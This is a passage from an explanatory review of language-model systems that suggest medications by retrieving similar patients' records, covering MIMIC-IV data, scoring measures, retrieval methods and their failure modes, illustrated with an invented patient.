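# Language models that suggest medications from the records of similar patients: how they work, how they are tested and where they can mislead prescribers

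## The prescribing task and the records behind it

Medication recommendation is the task of proposing a set of drugs, or drug classes, for a patient from that patient's record. Computer scientists have worked on it since the late 2010s, at first with models trained only for this task. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried software that searches a hospital's past records for similar patients, adds those cases to the input of a large language model (a program that generates text), and has the model propose drugs. Most of these systems are research prototypes. Their developers have tested them on past records, usually by counting how many suggested drugs match what doctors ordered at the time. This count measures agreement with doctors. Showing that the drugs suited the patient, or that patients fare better when doctors see the suggestions, requires separate evidence.

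### One prescribing decision

Mrs. Dunn, an invented patient, is 74 and arrives at a hospital with a fever and a cough. A chest X-ray shows pneumonia. She also has heart failure, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function based on a blood test, is 22, while healthy kidneys usually have a value above 90. At home she takes furosemide, metoprolol, metformin and atorvastatin. Years ago penicillin made her face swell.

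Her doctor has to decide what to start, what to continue, what to stop, and how much of each drug to give. One reasonable set of answers:

| Drug | Decision | Reason | Drug class and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levofloxacin (antibiotic) | Start, reduced dose | Treats pneumonia and is not a penicillin; the kidneys clear it | Quinolone antibacterials, J01M |
| Heparin (prevents clots) | Start | She will be in bed for days | Antithrombotic agents, B01A |
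| Insulin | Start | Controls blood sugar in place of metformin | Insulins, A10A |
| Furosemide (diuretic) | Continue, recheck dose | Removes excess fluid in heart failure | High-ceiling diuretics, C03C |
| Metoprolol | Continue | Heart failure | Beta blockers, C07A |
| Atorvastatin | Continue | Lowers cholesterol | Lipid-modifying agents, C10A |
| Metformin | Stop | Can accumulate dangerously when the kidneys filter this poorly | Glucose-lowering drugs other than insulin, A10B |

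A diagnosis of pneumonia does little to determine which drug and dose a patient should get. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,547 multiple-choice prescribing questions, gives the example of a patient with pneumonia, a penicillin allergy and end-stage kidney disease. The allergy rules out amoxicillin-clavulanate, otherwise a natural first choice, and the kidney disease means the levofloxacin dose must be changed.

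Prescribers have to weigh a patient's other diseases, allergies, earlier bad reactions and possible drug interactions, all under time pressure (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025, *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support*). Hospitals already run software that checks orders against fixed rules, but most of it uses only coded fields. Garza and colleagues note that clinicians often override its alerts because they find them irrelevant or too vague.

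Doctors also prescribe repeatedly for the same patient. If Mrs. Dunn's fever persists on day three, or her kidneys recover, her doctor revises the list. Chen and colleagues compared the sets of drugs that doctors ordered at different moments within the same hospital stay and found an average overlap of only 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Outpatient prescriptions change more slowly. *PACE-RAG* (Huh, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a system for patients with Parkinson's disease, treats each visit as a choice to maintain, add or remove drugs, with "maintain" as the default.

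### What the record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital file on a patient. Part of it is coded data, including age, laboratory values, diagnosis codes and drug orders. The rest is free text, such as doctors' notes, X-ray reports and the summary a doctor writes when the patient goes home.

Free-text notes contain much of what the codes leave out. Mrs. Dunn's codes might be "pneumonia", "heart failure, unspecified", "type 2 diabetes" and "chronic kidney disease". A note could add that she has been more breathless since Tuesday, that she had been skipping her furosemide, and what happened when she took penicillin. Garza and colleagues list allergies among the coded fields of an EHR, and many hospitals do code them. But Chen and colleagues, working with a public research database, found that past history, allergies and home drugs were typically recorded only in the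 notes, and they had to use a language model to extract them.

Many doctors write their notes in a four-part form known by its initials, SOAP. For Mrs. Dunn the parts might run as follows:

- Subjective, what the patient reports: fever, cough, worsening breathlessness.
- Objective, what staff measure or observe: temperature, the X-ray, an eGFR of 22.
- Assessment, the doctor's judgment: pneumonia, with kidney function worse than in spring.
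- Plan, what happens next: levofloxacin at a reduced dose, heparin, metformin stopped.

The prescription is in the Plan, so anyone testing a system on SOAP notes has to withhold that part of the current note. In *MedPlan*, Hsu, Dao and colleagues (2025) describe a system that follows the order of the note, first generating an Assessment from the Subjective and Objective parts and then a Plan from all three. They argue that a system should receive subjective and objective information separately, because doctors weigh a patient's report of painful breathing differently from a raised blood marker of heart damage.

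### MIMIC-IV and its codes

Hospitals rarely share their records, so most studies in this field use the same public source, MIMIC-IV, a de-identified database from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 3.1 covers 546,028 hospital stays by 223,452 people between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). Only 65,366 of these people had an intensive care stay, although papers sometimes describe MIMIC-IV as an intensive care database. Researchers must complete a training course and sign an agreement to get access.

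*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes separate tables for the drugs doctors ordered and the drugs nurses gave, the latter recorded by barcode scans at the bedside. Recommendation studies generally use the orders, and most tests treat them as the correct answers, although they have limits as a standard.

Diagnoses appear as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), such as I50.9 for unspecified heart failure. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* documentation, trained staff read the signed notes and determine the codes for billing when the patient is discharged. So the list for a hospital stay is complete only after the prescribing is over. If heparin caused Mrs. Dunn to bleed on day four, the bleed would be on her diagnosis list, and a system "predicting" her drugs from that list would be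 using information her doctor didn't have on day one.

Free-text notes are available in a separate release, *MIMIC-IV-Note*, which contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and about 2.3 million radiology reports. The MIMIC documentation lists no other kinds of note, so there are no daily progress notes or SOAP notes from the time of prescribing. Discharge summaries describe the whole stay in hindsight.

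Most studies group the drugs a model can suggest into classes from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, an international system with five levels. The codes in Mrs. Dunn's table are third-level classes. *ARMED* (Chung, Park and colleagues, 2026), a system tested on MIMIC-IV, uses 390 such classes. An average stay in its data has 12.8 diagnoses and 12.4 drug classes, so the task is to pick about a dozen of the 390 classes.

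Grouping drugs into classes makes the task manageable but loses distinctions that matter to a patient. The grouping does little harm in class C03C, which covers furosemide and two closely related drugs. But class B01A includes both heparin and enoxaparin, and Chen and colleagues note that only heparin is safe when the kidneys are severely impaired. A system that suggested enoxaparin for Mrs. Dunn would still be scored as correct, because the two drugs share a class. The codes also omit dose and route. Methotrexate, for example, treats rheumatoid arthritis at a low dose by mouth and is used as chemotherapy at a high dose into a vein.

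### Language models and retrieval

Developers train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model can then answer or continue text that a user supplies, called the prompt. In *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare*, a review of 70 studies, Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues (2025) name three weaknesses for medical use: the training data go out of date, the models produce false statements, and users cannot see where an answer came from.

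Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common remedy with three steps. Indexing splits a store of documents into pieces and converts each piece into a searchable form. Retrieval finds the pieces closest to the question. Generation puts those pieces into the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. The model needs no retraining, and a user can inspect the documents used for an answer.

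In medicine, the store usually holds guidelines, textbooks or research papers, but it can also hold the records of other patients. *MED-COPILOT*, a paper on another 2026 system, argues that clinical RAG systems still make too little use of evidence from similar patients.

One argument for using past patients' records is that guidelines address diseases separately. A pneumonia guideline and a heart failure guideline each cover their own disease, but neither fully covers Mrs. Dunn's combination of problems. Huh and colleagues argue that advice retrieved from guidelines is too general for patients whose illnesses take different courses, and that an experienced physician's working knowledge is hard to find in such documents. Garza and colleagues want recommendations to reflect the institution's own practice, and they value a doctor's ability to trace a suggestion back to an actual earlier case.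 *TreatRAG* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds that real cases can improve a general-purpose model without the expense of training it. However, these cases record what doctors did. If a similar patient received levofloxacin, the order alone doesn't show that it was the right choice.

The idea of using similar patients' records is older than language models. Chung and colleagues name case-based reasoning as a forerunner. This method solves a new problem by finding a similar solved one and reusing its solution, and researchers applied it to clinical decisions well before RAG existed.

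The more direct predecessors are recommenders that learn from thousands of past prescriptions without using a general language model. Two of them, GAMENet (2019) and SafeDrug (2021), recur as points of comparison. GAMENet combines a patient's coded history with a network of known drug interactions. SafeDrug adds the drugs' molecular structure to suggest safer combinations. Each chooses from a fixed list of drug classes, 145 for GAMENet and 131 for SafeDrug by Chen and colleagues' count. A hospital with a different list would have to retrain the model. The language-model studies largely adopted the test used for these recommenders, in which the model receives diagnosis codes and returns one combined set of drug classes for a whole hospital stay.

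### Notes or diagnosis lists

Many of the newer systems are described as working from clinical notes but were given diagnosis lists instead, at least in the tests that produced their main results.

| Study and data | What the system takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues, Parkinson's patients | SOAP notes from one Korean hospital | Named drugs |
| Huh and colleagues, MIMIC-IV | Diagnosis and prescription tables | ATC codes |
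| Liu and colleagues, MIMIC-IV | Current diagnoses; diagnoses and drugs from earlier visits | Third-level ATC classes |
| Chung and colleagues, MIMIC-IV | Current diagnosis titles; diagnoses and drugs from earlier visits | Third-level ATC classes |
| Hsu and colleagues, one Taiwanese hospital | SOAP notes | A Plan in free text |
| Garza and colleagues, one Baltimore emergency department | Coded fields and notes | Yes or no on three painkiller questions |

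Huh and colleagues define their method in terms of a "current clinical note". That term fits the records of their 947 Parkinson's patients. For MIMIC-IV, they list only the admissions, diagnoses, diagnosis titles and prescriptions tables, so the "note" there can contain only information from those tables. Liu and colleagues compare text generated from a template that lists diagnoses and drugs visit by visit, though they write that their matching suits "the structure and semantics of clinical narratives". Chung and colleagues say explicitly that they use diagnosis titles.

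A system could infer from Mrs. Dunn's diagnosis list that she needs an antibiotic, a diuretic and something for diabetes, but the list would lack the facts that decided most of her doctor's choices. It would include "chronic kidney disease" but not her eGFR of 22, and it would include her penicillin reaction only if a coder had entered it.

The studies that do use notes have a narrower scope or produce a different output. Hsu and colleagues started with 350,684 SOAP notes and generated the whole Plan section, which may include tests and lifestyle advice as well as drugs. Garza and colleagues had 68,969 emergency visits but asked only whether the doctor prescribed a non-opioid painkiller, an opioid, or an opioid at a standard dose. Medical RAG studies generally report little about their patients. In *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*, Miao, Zhao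 and colleagues (2025) checked 67 studies against a reporting guideline and found 87.30% adherence on model architecture but 6.56% on patient demographics. They attributed the gap to early-stage work that often involved no real patient data.

### Scoring a suggested list

Suppose the record for Mrs. Dunn contains the six classes that her doctor started or continued: J01M, B01A, A10A, C03C, C07A and C10A. A system suggests five: J01M, B01A, C03C, C07A and A10B. Four of the five match. The system misses insulin (A10A) and the statin (C10A), and it keeps metformin's class (A10B).

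- Precision is the share of suggested classes that the record contains: 4/5 = 0.80.
- Recall is the share of recorded classes that the system suggested: 4/6 = 0.67.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low: 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73.
- Jaccard similarity is the number of shared classes divided by the number of different classes on either list: 4/7 = 0.57.

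For a single patient, F1 and Jaccard similarity (J) can each be calculated from the other. If m is the number of matches, s the number of suggested classes and r the number of recorded classes, then F1 = 2m/(s + r) and J = m/(s + r − m). Since 1 + J = (s + r)/(s + r − m), dividing 2J by 1 + J gives 2m/(s + r), so F1 = 2J/(1 + J). For Mrs. Dunn, J is 4/7, so F1 is 2 × (4/7) / (11/7) = 8/11, or 0.73, as before.

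The formula does not hold for averages over many patients. If one patient has a perfect list (J = 1) and another has no matches (J = 0), average J and average F1 are both 0.5, but the formula would give an F1 of 0.67. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the best model by F1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has an average Jaccard similarity of 69.9% and an average F1 of 77.1%, while the formula would give about 82%. Similarly, Chung and colleagues compute F1 for each hospital stay and then average the results, so their F1 is not the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall printed beside it.

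None of the four measures accounts for how serious an error is. Continuing metformin counts against Mrs. Dunn's list as much as adding a harmless vitamin would, and leaving out insulin counts against it as much as leaving out the statin.

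## How similar patients are found

Before a language model can use similar patients to suggest drugs for Mrs. Dunn, software has to find those patients. In the MIMIC-IV studies, the retrieval pool (the set of past records that the system may search) holds more than 400,000 hospital stays, and the prompt has room for only a few of them. The search has five steps:

1. Build the query. The system takes part of the current record to search with, perhaps the whole diagnosis list or perhaps one symptom.
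2. Index the pool. It converts every past record into a form that it can compare with the query.
3. Score. It calculates a number for how alike the query and each record are.
4. Apply a threshold. It drops records that score too low.
5. Rank. It sorts the remaining records and keeps the best few.

The similarity score measures how alike two texts or two lists of codes are, so two patients can have a high score even when they need different drugs.

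### Word overlap

TreatRAG, a system by Liu and colleagues, uses the simplest kind of score. It splits the text of each record into N-grams, which are runs of N consecutive words. It compares two records by Jaccard similarity, the measure introduced above for drug lists, but counts shared N-grams instead of shared drug classes.

Liu and colleagues chose this score partly because a user can check which words two records share. They do not give a value for N, but Huh and colleagues used word pairs (N = 2) when they rebuilt TreatRAG to compare it with their own system.

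Comparing short clinical phrases by their word pairs can give badly wrong results. "No history of GI bleeding" (GI stands for gastrointestinal) contains four pairs: "no history", "history of", "of GI" and "GI bleeding". "History of GI bleeding" contains the last three, so the phrases share three of four distinct pairs and score 0.75. But a doctor would usually avoid giving ibuprofen and related painkillers to a patient who has bled from the stomach, and might choose acetaminophen instead, because ibuprofen and related drugs can cause bleeding. "Renal failure" and "kidney failure" mean the same thing but score 0 because they share no pairs.

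Negation is less common in diagnosis lists than in notes, since a list mostly names conditions that the patient has. But the ICD, for example, has separate titles for "Hypertensive heart disease with heart failure" and "Hypertensive heart disease without heart failure". The two titles share three of their seven distinct word pairs, a score of 0.43, and four of their six distinct words, a score of 0.67.

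TreatRAG keeps a past case only if its similarity score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores for Mrs. Dunn average 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the cut-off is 0.06 + 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.12. A record would then pass even if only an eighth of all the different N-grams in the two records appeared in both. So the rule selects cases that are unusually similar to hers compared with the others, even if none is very similar. Usually fewer than six cases remain. If none passes, the model gets no cases, which Liu and colleagues prefer to giving it misleading ones.

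The researchers compared this search with four alternatives by checking how well the resulting drug lists matched the recorded prescriptions. One alternative, TF-IDF, also compares words but gives more weight to rare ones. The other three use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The table gives F1 scores for the four small language models they tested.

| Search method | BioGPT | BioMistral | Phi-3 | Flan-T5 |
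|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Word overlap (from the main results) | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Weighted words (TF-IDF) | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| One embedding for the full history | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| One embedding per visit | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Visit embeddings averaged per patient | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The paper is inconsistent about which method performed best. Its text ranks Jaccard word overlap first for all models, but the caption of the comparison table ranks TF-IDF with BioMistral first, at 0.52. That table has no row for word overlap, which may explain the caption. The main results, at 0.54, support the text if they come from the same setup. The text also ranks visit embeddings above full-history embeddings, but full-history embeddings have higher F1 scores for three of the four models.

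Plain word matching did at least as well as embeddings in TreatRAG. A likely reason is that TreatRAG writes its records from a template with standard diagnosis titles, so the same condition nearly always appears in the same words.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Embeddings can match texts that share few words. A trained model converts each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and tends to put texts with related meanings, such as "renal failure" and "kidney failure", close together.

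The usual score is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. *Unlocking electronic health records*, which describes a question-answering system for patient records, gives the standard formula:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each length is 5, so the score is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. That system uses embeddings of 1,536 numbers each. It splits long notes at section headings and paragraph breaks before embedding them, so that one vector does not have to represent a whole hospital stay.

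Huh and colleagues found that embedding search led to a slightly higher F1 on their Parkinson's notes than BM25, a standard word-matching formula (81.0% against 79.0%). Liu and colleagues found the opposite, but the texts differ. Doctors describe a tremor or a fall in many different ways, while a diagnosis title has fixed wording.

The choice of embedding model matters too. PACE-RAG (Huh and colleagues) and ARMED (Chung and colleagues) both use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose model. In the benchmark from *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025), this model averaged 0.34 on medical retrieval tasks, while the other general-purpose sentence-embedding models listed with it scored between 0.35 and 0.40. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviation across tasks, which was about 0.33. A model that the benchmark's developers had trained on medical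 text scored highest in every type of task.

Training on a hospital's own documents may help more. Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, trained an embedding model on 400,000 documents from a German hospital and about 11 million questions that a language model had written about them. Mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how highly the search ranks relevant passages, rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The final answers improved more when the system searched across many patients than when it searched one patient's file. This is encouraging for patient-similarity retrieval, which always searches across patients, although the questions were about facts in a document rather than which patients were alike.

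### Searching by single findings

A query that contains the whole diagnosis list can find patients who are similar in the wrong respects. A past patient with heart failure, diabetes, kidney disease and a broken wrist matches three of Mrs. Dunn's four conditions. But that patient's record has no information about treating pneumonia, the reason Mrs. Dunn is in the hospital.

PACE-RAG instead searches by individual findings. A language model picks out at most two phrases in the current note that describe a problem needing treatment. It must copy them word for word, which is meant to stop it from inventing symptoms. For the Parkinson's data, the instructions also forbid broad phrases such as "Parkinson's disease", since they would match too many records. If the patient is stable or improving, the model must return an empty list, and no search takes place.

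For each phrase, PACE-RAG retrieves up to seven past cases with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, so a patient can have at most 14. The Parkinson's pool holds the latest SOAP note from each of 266 patients. PACE-RAG compares each phrase from the Subjective or Assessment section of the current note only with the same section of past notes.

In MIMIC-IV, the phrases are diagnosis titles, and each record in the pool lists the conditions from a patient's most recent stay. For Mrs. Dunn, the model might pick "pneumonia" and "heart failure, unspecified". The search would then leave out her kidney disease, though the later prompt would still include it. The instructions also exclude phrases that only describe a patient's history or status. A past stomach ulcer has the ICD title "Personal history of peptic ulcer disease", so the model should not search for it, even though it affects which painkiller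 is safe.

Huh and colleagues checked whether the phrases were relevant by having another language model, GPT-4o, compare them with the drugs that the Parkinson's patients received. The average rating was 3.79 out of 5, and more than half of the cases got a 4 or 5. Because the phrases were compared with the drugs prescribed, a phrase about a symptom that deserved treatment but was overlooked by the doctor could get a low rating.

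They also measured what share of the different drugs in the retrieved cases the current patient had received too. For their version of TreatRAG, this share was 49.3% with one retrieved case and 33.2% with seven, because each extra case adds routine drugs that have little to do with the current patient. PACE-RAG's share was 37.2% with seven cases. Searching by single findings therefore helped somewhat, but nearly two-thirds of the different drugs in PACE-RAG's retrieved cases were still ones the patient had not received.

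The threshold affected results more than the number of cases did. With up to seven cases per phrase, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 increased F1 on the Parkinson's data from 78.3% to 81.0%. At 0.9, changing the limit between three, seven and ten cases made almost no difference. Perhaps so few records reach 0.9 that the limit rarely applies. F1 stayed between 80.7% and 81.0% whether one, two, three or five phrases were allowed.

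A similarity threshold of 0.9 has no fixed clinical meaning. *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language* (2026) describes a search of obstetric notes for such language. At a cosine threshold of 0.75, an average of 64 of 93 candidate passages were correct, and higher thresholds gave more precise results. The study recommends setting the threshold for each use, low where missing a rare case would be harmful and high where false matches would be, and both concerns apply to prescribing.

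### Widening the search when matches are weak

Chung and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a patient's diagnoses alone whether a search will succeed, because that also depends on which other patients are in the pool. A complicated patient may have several close matches even when a seemingly simple one has none. ARMED therefore searches once with the full diagnosis list and uses the scores from that search to decide what to do next.

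| Result of the first search | Next step | Share of 1,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| At least two cases score 0.80 or more, the best scores at least 0.88, and the average is at least 0.84 | Stop ("sufficient") | 44.9% |
| At least two cases score 0.80 or more, but the best or the average is too low | Keep these cases and add more from narrower searches ("supplement") | 44.8% |
| Fewer than two cases score 0.80 or more | Replace the results with those of narrower searches ("fallback") | 10.3% |

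These shares come from a run in which ARMED did not use the patient's own earlier visits. Its suggestions matched the recorded drugs most closely for admissions where the first search was enough, and least closely for those that needed the fallback.

For the narrower searches, a small language model splits the diagnosis list into more focused queries. Mrs. Dunn's list might become one query about pneumonia with heart failure and another about diabetes with kidney disease. If a query finds fewer than two cases at the 0.80 threshold, the model rewrites it and tries again, up to three times. If the rewrites fail, a "rescue" search uses the query's original wording and a lower threshold. If that also finds no cases, the query adds nothing to the prompt.

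ARMED then reranks the cases with a second model. This reranker takes the query and a past case together as input, which allows a closer comparison than making a separate vector for each. Its training data came from MS MARCO, a collection of general search questions, so it was not trained specifically to identify cases that are useful for prescribing.

PACE-RAG accepts only phrases that are in the record, so it may find nothing when the record uses unusual wording. ARMED can try other wordings, but rewriting may change the meaning. For example, if "acute kidney failure" became "kidney disease", the search would find more patients, many of whom would need different treatment.

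The sufficiency test can also give odd results, because additional cases that pass the first threshold can lower the average score. If five cases pass, one with a score of 0.95 and four with 0.81, their average is 0.838, and ARMED would widen the search despite having an excellent match. If only the best three had been in the pool, the average would be 0.857 and the search would stop. Chung and colleagues present all these thresholds as fixed settings for their experiment and do not claim that they are the best ones.

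### Codes first, then text

The systems described so far compare texts. *Experience Retrieval-Augmentation with Electronic Health Records Enables Accurate Discharge QA* (Ou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ExpRAG, which compares codes first and then uses text.

The first step calculates separate Jaccard similarities between the current patient's diagnosis, drug and procedure codes and those of each past patient. It averages the three similarities with equal weights and keeps the 15 highest-scoring patients. If Mrs. Dunn and a past patient had similarities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, their overall score would be 0.30. The second step searches the discharge reports of those 15 patients for passages relevant to the question. For a question about discharge drugs, it might find a paragraph explaining why a doctor changed a dose.

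Ou and colleagues tested this on 1,280 multiple-choice questions they built from MIMIC-IV, covering diagnoses, discharge drugs and instructions for after discharge. They compared ExpRAG with a system that ranked the same discharge reports by embedding similarity. Across nine language models, ExpRAG's scores were on average 5.2% higher in relative terms. On the drug questions, for example, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 0.636 to 0.678, or about 7%. A few scores fell, including Qwen3-30B's on the same questions, from 0.366 to 0.355.

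Some of ExpRAG's gain over the embedding search may come from extra information. ExpRAG's ranking uses the current patient's billing codes for diagnoses, while the embedding search used the question, the answer options and a description of the patient. A doctor writing the discharge prescription would not yet have the final list of codes.

The choice of patients also favours a method that depends on codes. Ou and colleagues kept only patients with 3 to 40 entries in each of the three categories, which cut the number of patients from 320,000 to 28,000. Mrs. Dunn, who has had little more than an X-ray, might well have too few procedure codes to qualify.

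A separate experiment tested how well ExpRAG ranks patients by similarity. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how similar pairs of patients were, and ExpRAG's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.669, compared with 0.640 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. But GPT-4o-mini based its ratings on diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, the same three categories that ExpRAG uses, so the test favored ExpRAG.

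GPT-3.5 did better on drug questions when the search matched patients on diagnosis, procedure and drug codes together, with an F1 of 0.371. Matching on drug codes alone gave 0.322, and matching on diagnosis and procedure codes without drugs gave 0.305.

Comparing codes avoids the problem of different wordings, but two codes match only if they are identical. Unspecified heart failure and chronic systolic heart failure have different codes, so they count as unrelated. ExpRAG uses National Drug Codes, which differ between manufacturers and package sizes, so two patients on the same drug can fail to match. It also leaves out laboratory results, as Ou and colleagues acknowledge.

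### What a similarity score can miss

A single fact can rule out a drug while barely changing the similarity score. Suppose two notes are identical and contain 200 different word pairs, and someone adds "allergic to penicillin" to the end of one. This creates at most three new pairs, so the similarity is still at least 200/203, or about 0.985. Yet an antibiotic that was right for the first patient could be dangerous for the patient with the allergy.

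Kidney function raises a different problem because it is recorded as a number. In word matching, an eGFR of 22 is no closer to 23 than to 92. Embeddings do not reliably fix this, since general-purpose training does not specify how much a difference in a measurement should count. *QureRadEmbed* (2026), a paper on comparing radiology reports, makes this point about measurements, severity and which side of the body a finding is on. Systems that search by diagnosis list do not include the eGFR in the query.

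A patient's record may list pregnancy as one entry among many, or omit it if she came in for something else. The search could therefore score two 30-year-old women with the same infection as almost identical when only one is pregnant, although doctors generally avoid doxycycline and several other antibiotics in pregnancy.

A stomach bleed last week affects today's prescription more than one 20 years ago, but a note may describe either as "history of GI bleeding". The age of the retrieved case also matters, because prescribing habits change. MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022, but its publishers shifted each patient's dates to protect privacy, so the database gives only an approximate range of years for when a doctor wrote a prescription.

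### Negation in clinical embeddings

Available experiments suggest that embeddings are often no better than word pairs at separating "history of GI bleeding" from "no history of GI bleeding", although embeddings represent meaning.

*No means ‘No’* (2022) reports that three biomedical language models, BioBERT, PubMedBERT and BioELECTRA, gave a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to every tested pair of sentences in which one negated the other. That number probably overstates how poorly the models handle negation, because models not trained to compare sentences tend to give high scores to unrelated sentences too. But models built to compare texts also have trouble with negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models failed a simple test of whether they could tell a negated sentence from one that agreed with the original. *A Comprehensive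 Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) reports that embedding-based search does worse on queries that contain negation.

Searches for medical images can also mishandle negation. In *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025), a chest X-ray model often returned images that showed fluid around the lungs when the query said there was none. Further training improved accuracy on negated queries by about 10% to 15%, depending on the method, but lost some accuracy on ordinary queries. The test set had only 70 images.

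It is less clear how much negation matters for finding similar patients. In *Effects of Negation and Uncertainty Stratification on Text-Derived Patient Profile Similarity*, Slater, Karwath and colleagues (2021) extracted mentions of symptoms and other findings from the notes of 1,000 hospital visits in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. Of 43,953 mentions, 8,057 were negated. They then ranked the visits by similarity and checked whether a patient with the same main diagnosis was among the ten closest. This was true for 60.6% of visits when they included every mention, 61.5% when they removed the negated ones, and 61.9% when they also removed the uncertain ones.

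So ignoring negation worsened the results only slightly on average. Slater and colleagues point out that negated findings are also informative, because a doctor who writes "no chest pain" had a reason to ask about it. They suggest that future methods should compare negated findings separately instead of just deleting them. However, their test was about matching diagnoses, so it would not reveal when a method wrongly treats two patients as similar because they share a diagnosis. Those patients can need different drugs if, for example, only one has had a stomach bleed. None of the experiments described here measured how negation affects drug suggestions.

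Hospital search tools can handle negation by labeling each medical concept in a document as present or negated before anyone searches. *Evaluation of Doc’EDS* (2022) describes a tool that does this for more than 17 million documents at a French university hospital. A user can ask for documents in which GI bleeding appears as present at least once and never as negated. The evaluation found good results for negation and average results for hypothetical statements, such as a mention of a disease that a doctor only suspects.

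A system could also store allergies, kidney function and pregnancy as separate fields, and exclude or flag past cases that differ on them. TreatRAG, PACE-RAG, ARMED and ExpRAG have no such filter in their search stages. Strict filtering would shrink the pool most for patients with unusual combinations of conditions, who already have the fewest close matches. The record of a past patient without a penicillin allergy could still help with treating Mrs. Dunn's heart failure, as long as the model did not copy the antibiotic.

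## How retrieved cases become a drug list

Suppose a search has found three past patients who resemble Mrs. Dunn. They are invented too.

| Retrieved patient | Conditions | Drugs ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia, heart failure, diabetes | Amoxicillin-clavulanate, heparin, insulin, furosemide, metoprolol |
| 2 | Pneumonia, heart failure | Amoxicillin-clavulanate, heparin, furosemide, metoprolol, atorvastatin |
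| 3 | Pneumonia, diabetes, chronic kidney disease | Levofloxacin, heparin, insulin |

Two of the three received amoxicillin-clavulanate, which contains a penicillin and could be dangerous for her. Systems differ in how much they process such cases before a language model chooses drugs, and in how much they restrict its choice.

### Pasting cases into the prompt

The simplest design copies the retrieved cases, prescriptions included, into the prompt next to the current patient's record. Garza and colleagues describe a pipeline of this kind with five components:

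1. Preprocessing converts diagnoses, laboratory results and drugs to standard codes, splits notes into sections, puts events in time order, and removes names, dates and other identifiers.
2. An embedding model turns the coded data and notes into a vector.
3. A search finds the past cases with the closest vectors and returns them with the treatments prescribed.
4. A template combines an instruction, the current patient's data and the retrieved cases into one prompt.
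5. A language model writes a ranked list of treatments, optionally with reasons and references to particular cases.

One example prompt is a request for a pain management plan for a 65-year-old man with osteoarthritis and chronic lower back pain, which he rates 7 out of 10. He has no history of GI bleeding or opioid use. The two retrieved patients are men aged 67 and 63 with similar pain, and the entry for each ends with a recommendation to start acetaminophen, 650 mg every six hours as needed. The model's output repeats that recommendation word for word.

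Acetaminophen is a reasonable choice for this man, but the example doesn't show whether the model reasoned about his case or copied the drug from the retrieved patients. Ibuprofen might also suit a patient who has never had a GI bleed, and the output doesn't explain why acetaminophen would be better. If both retrieved patients had received ibuprofen, a model that copies would have suggested ibuprofen, even to a man with a recent bleed.

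Garza and colleagues warn about "echoing a single treatment pattern" and write that the retrieved cases should be diverse as well as similar, but their published algorithm has no step to make them diverse. It keeps every case above a similarity threshold and joins them all to the patient's record. When the prompt gets too long, the system summarizes the text or drops the lowest-ranked cases. For Mrs. Dunn, that could mean losing patient 3, the only one who received levofloxacin.

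TreatRAG also pastes cases directly into the prompt. The prompt goes visit by visit and ends with the cue "Then, the patient should be prescribed:", which the model completes. Liu and colleagues explain that TreatRAG may summarize or omit older visits to save space. If a coder had last entered Mrs. Dunn's penicillin allergy years ago, this step could remove it from the prompt.

With the three cases above in its prompt, a model might well suggest amoxicillin-clavulanate because most of the similar patients received it. Huh and colleagues call this tendency majority bias. When they rebuilt TreatRAG for comparison, they added an instruction to use similar cases "only as a secondary reference". This may help, but the software cannot enforce the instruction.

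### Adding an assessment or guidelines

MedPlan writes an Assessment and then a Plan, and adds similar patients' cases to the prompt at both stages. For the Assessment, a search finds 80 candidate notes from other patients, and a reranker keeps ten. The Assessment then becomes part of the query for a second search, which retrieves ten complete notes, including their Plans. At each stage, the prompt also includes up to 20 of the patient's own earlier notes. Hsu and colleagues trained a separate language model for each stage on the hospital's notes, whereas TreatRAG, PACE-RAG and ARMED use existing models without further training.

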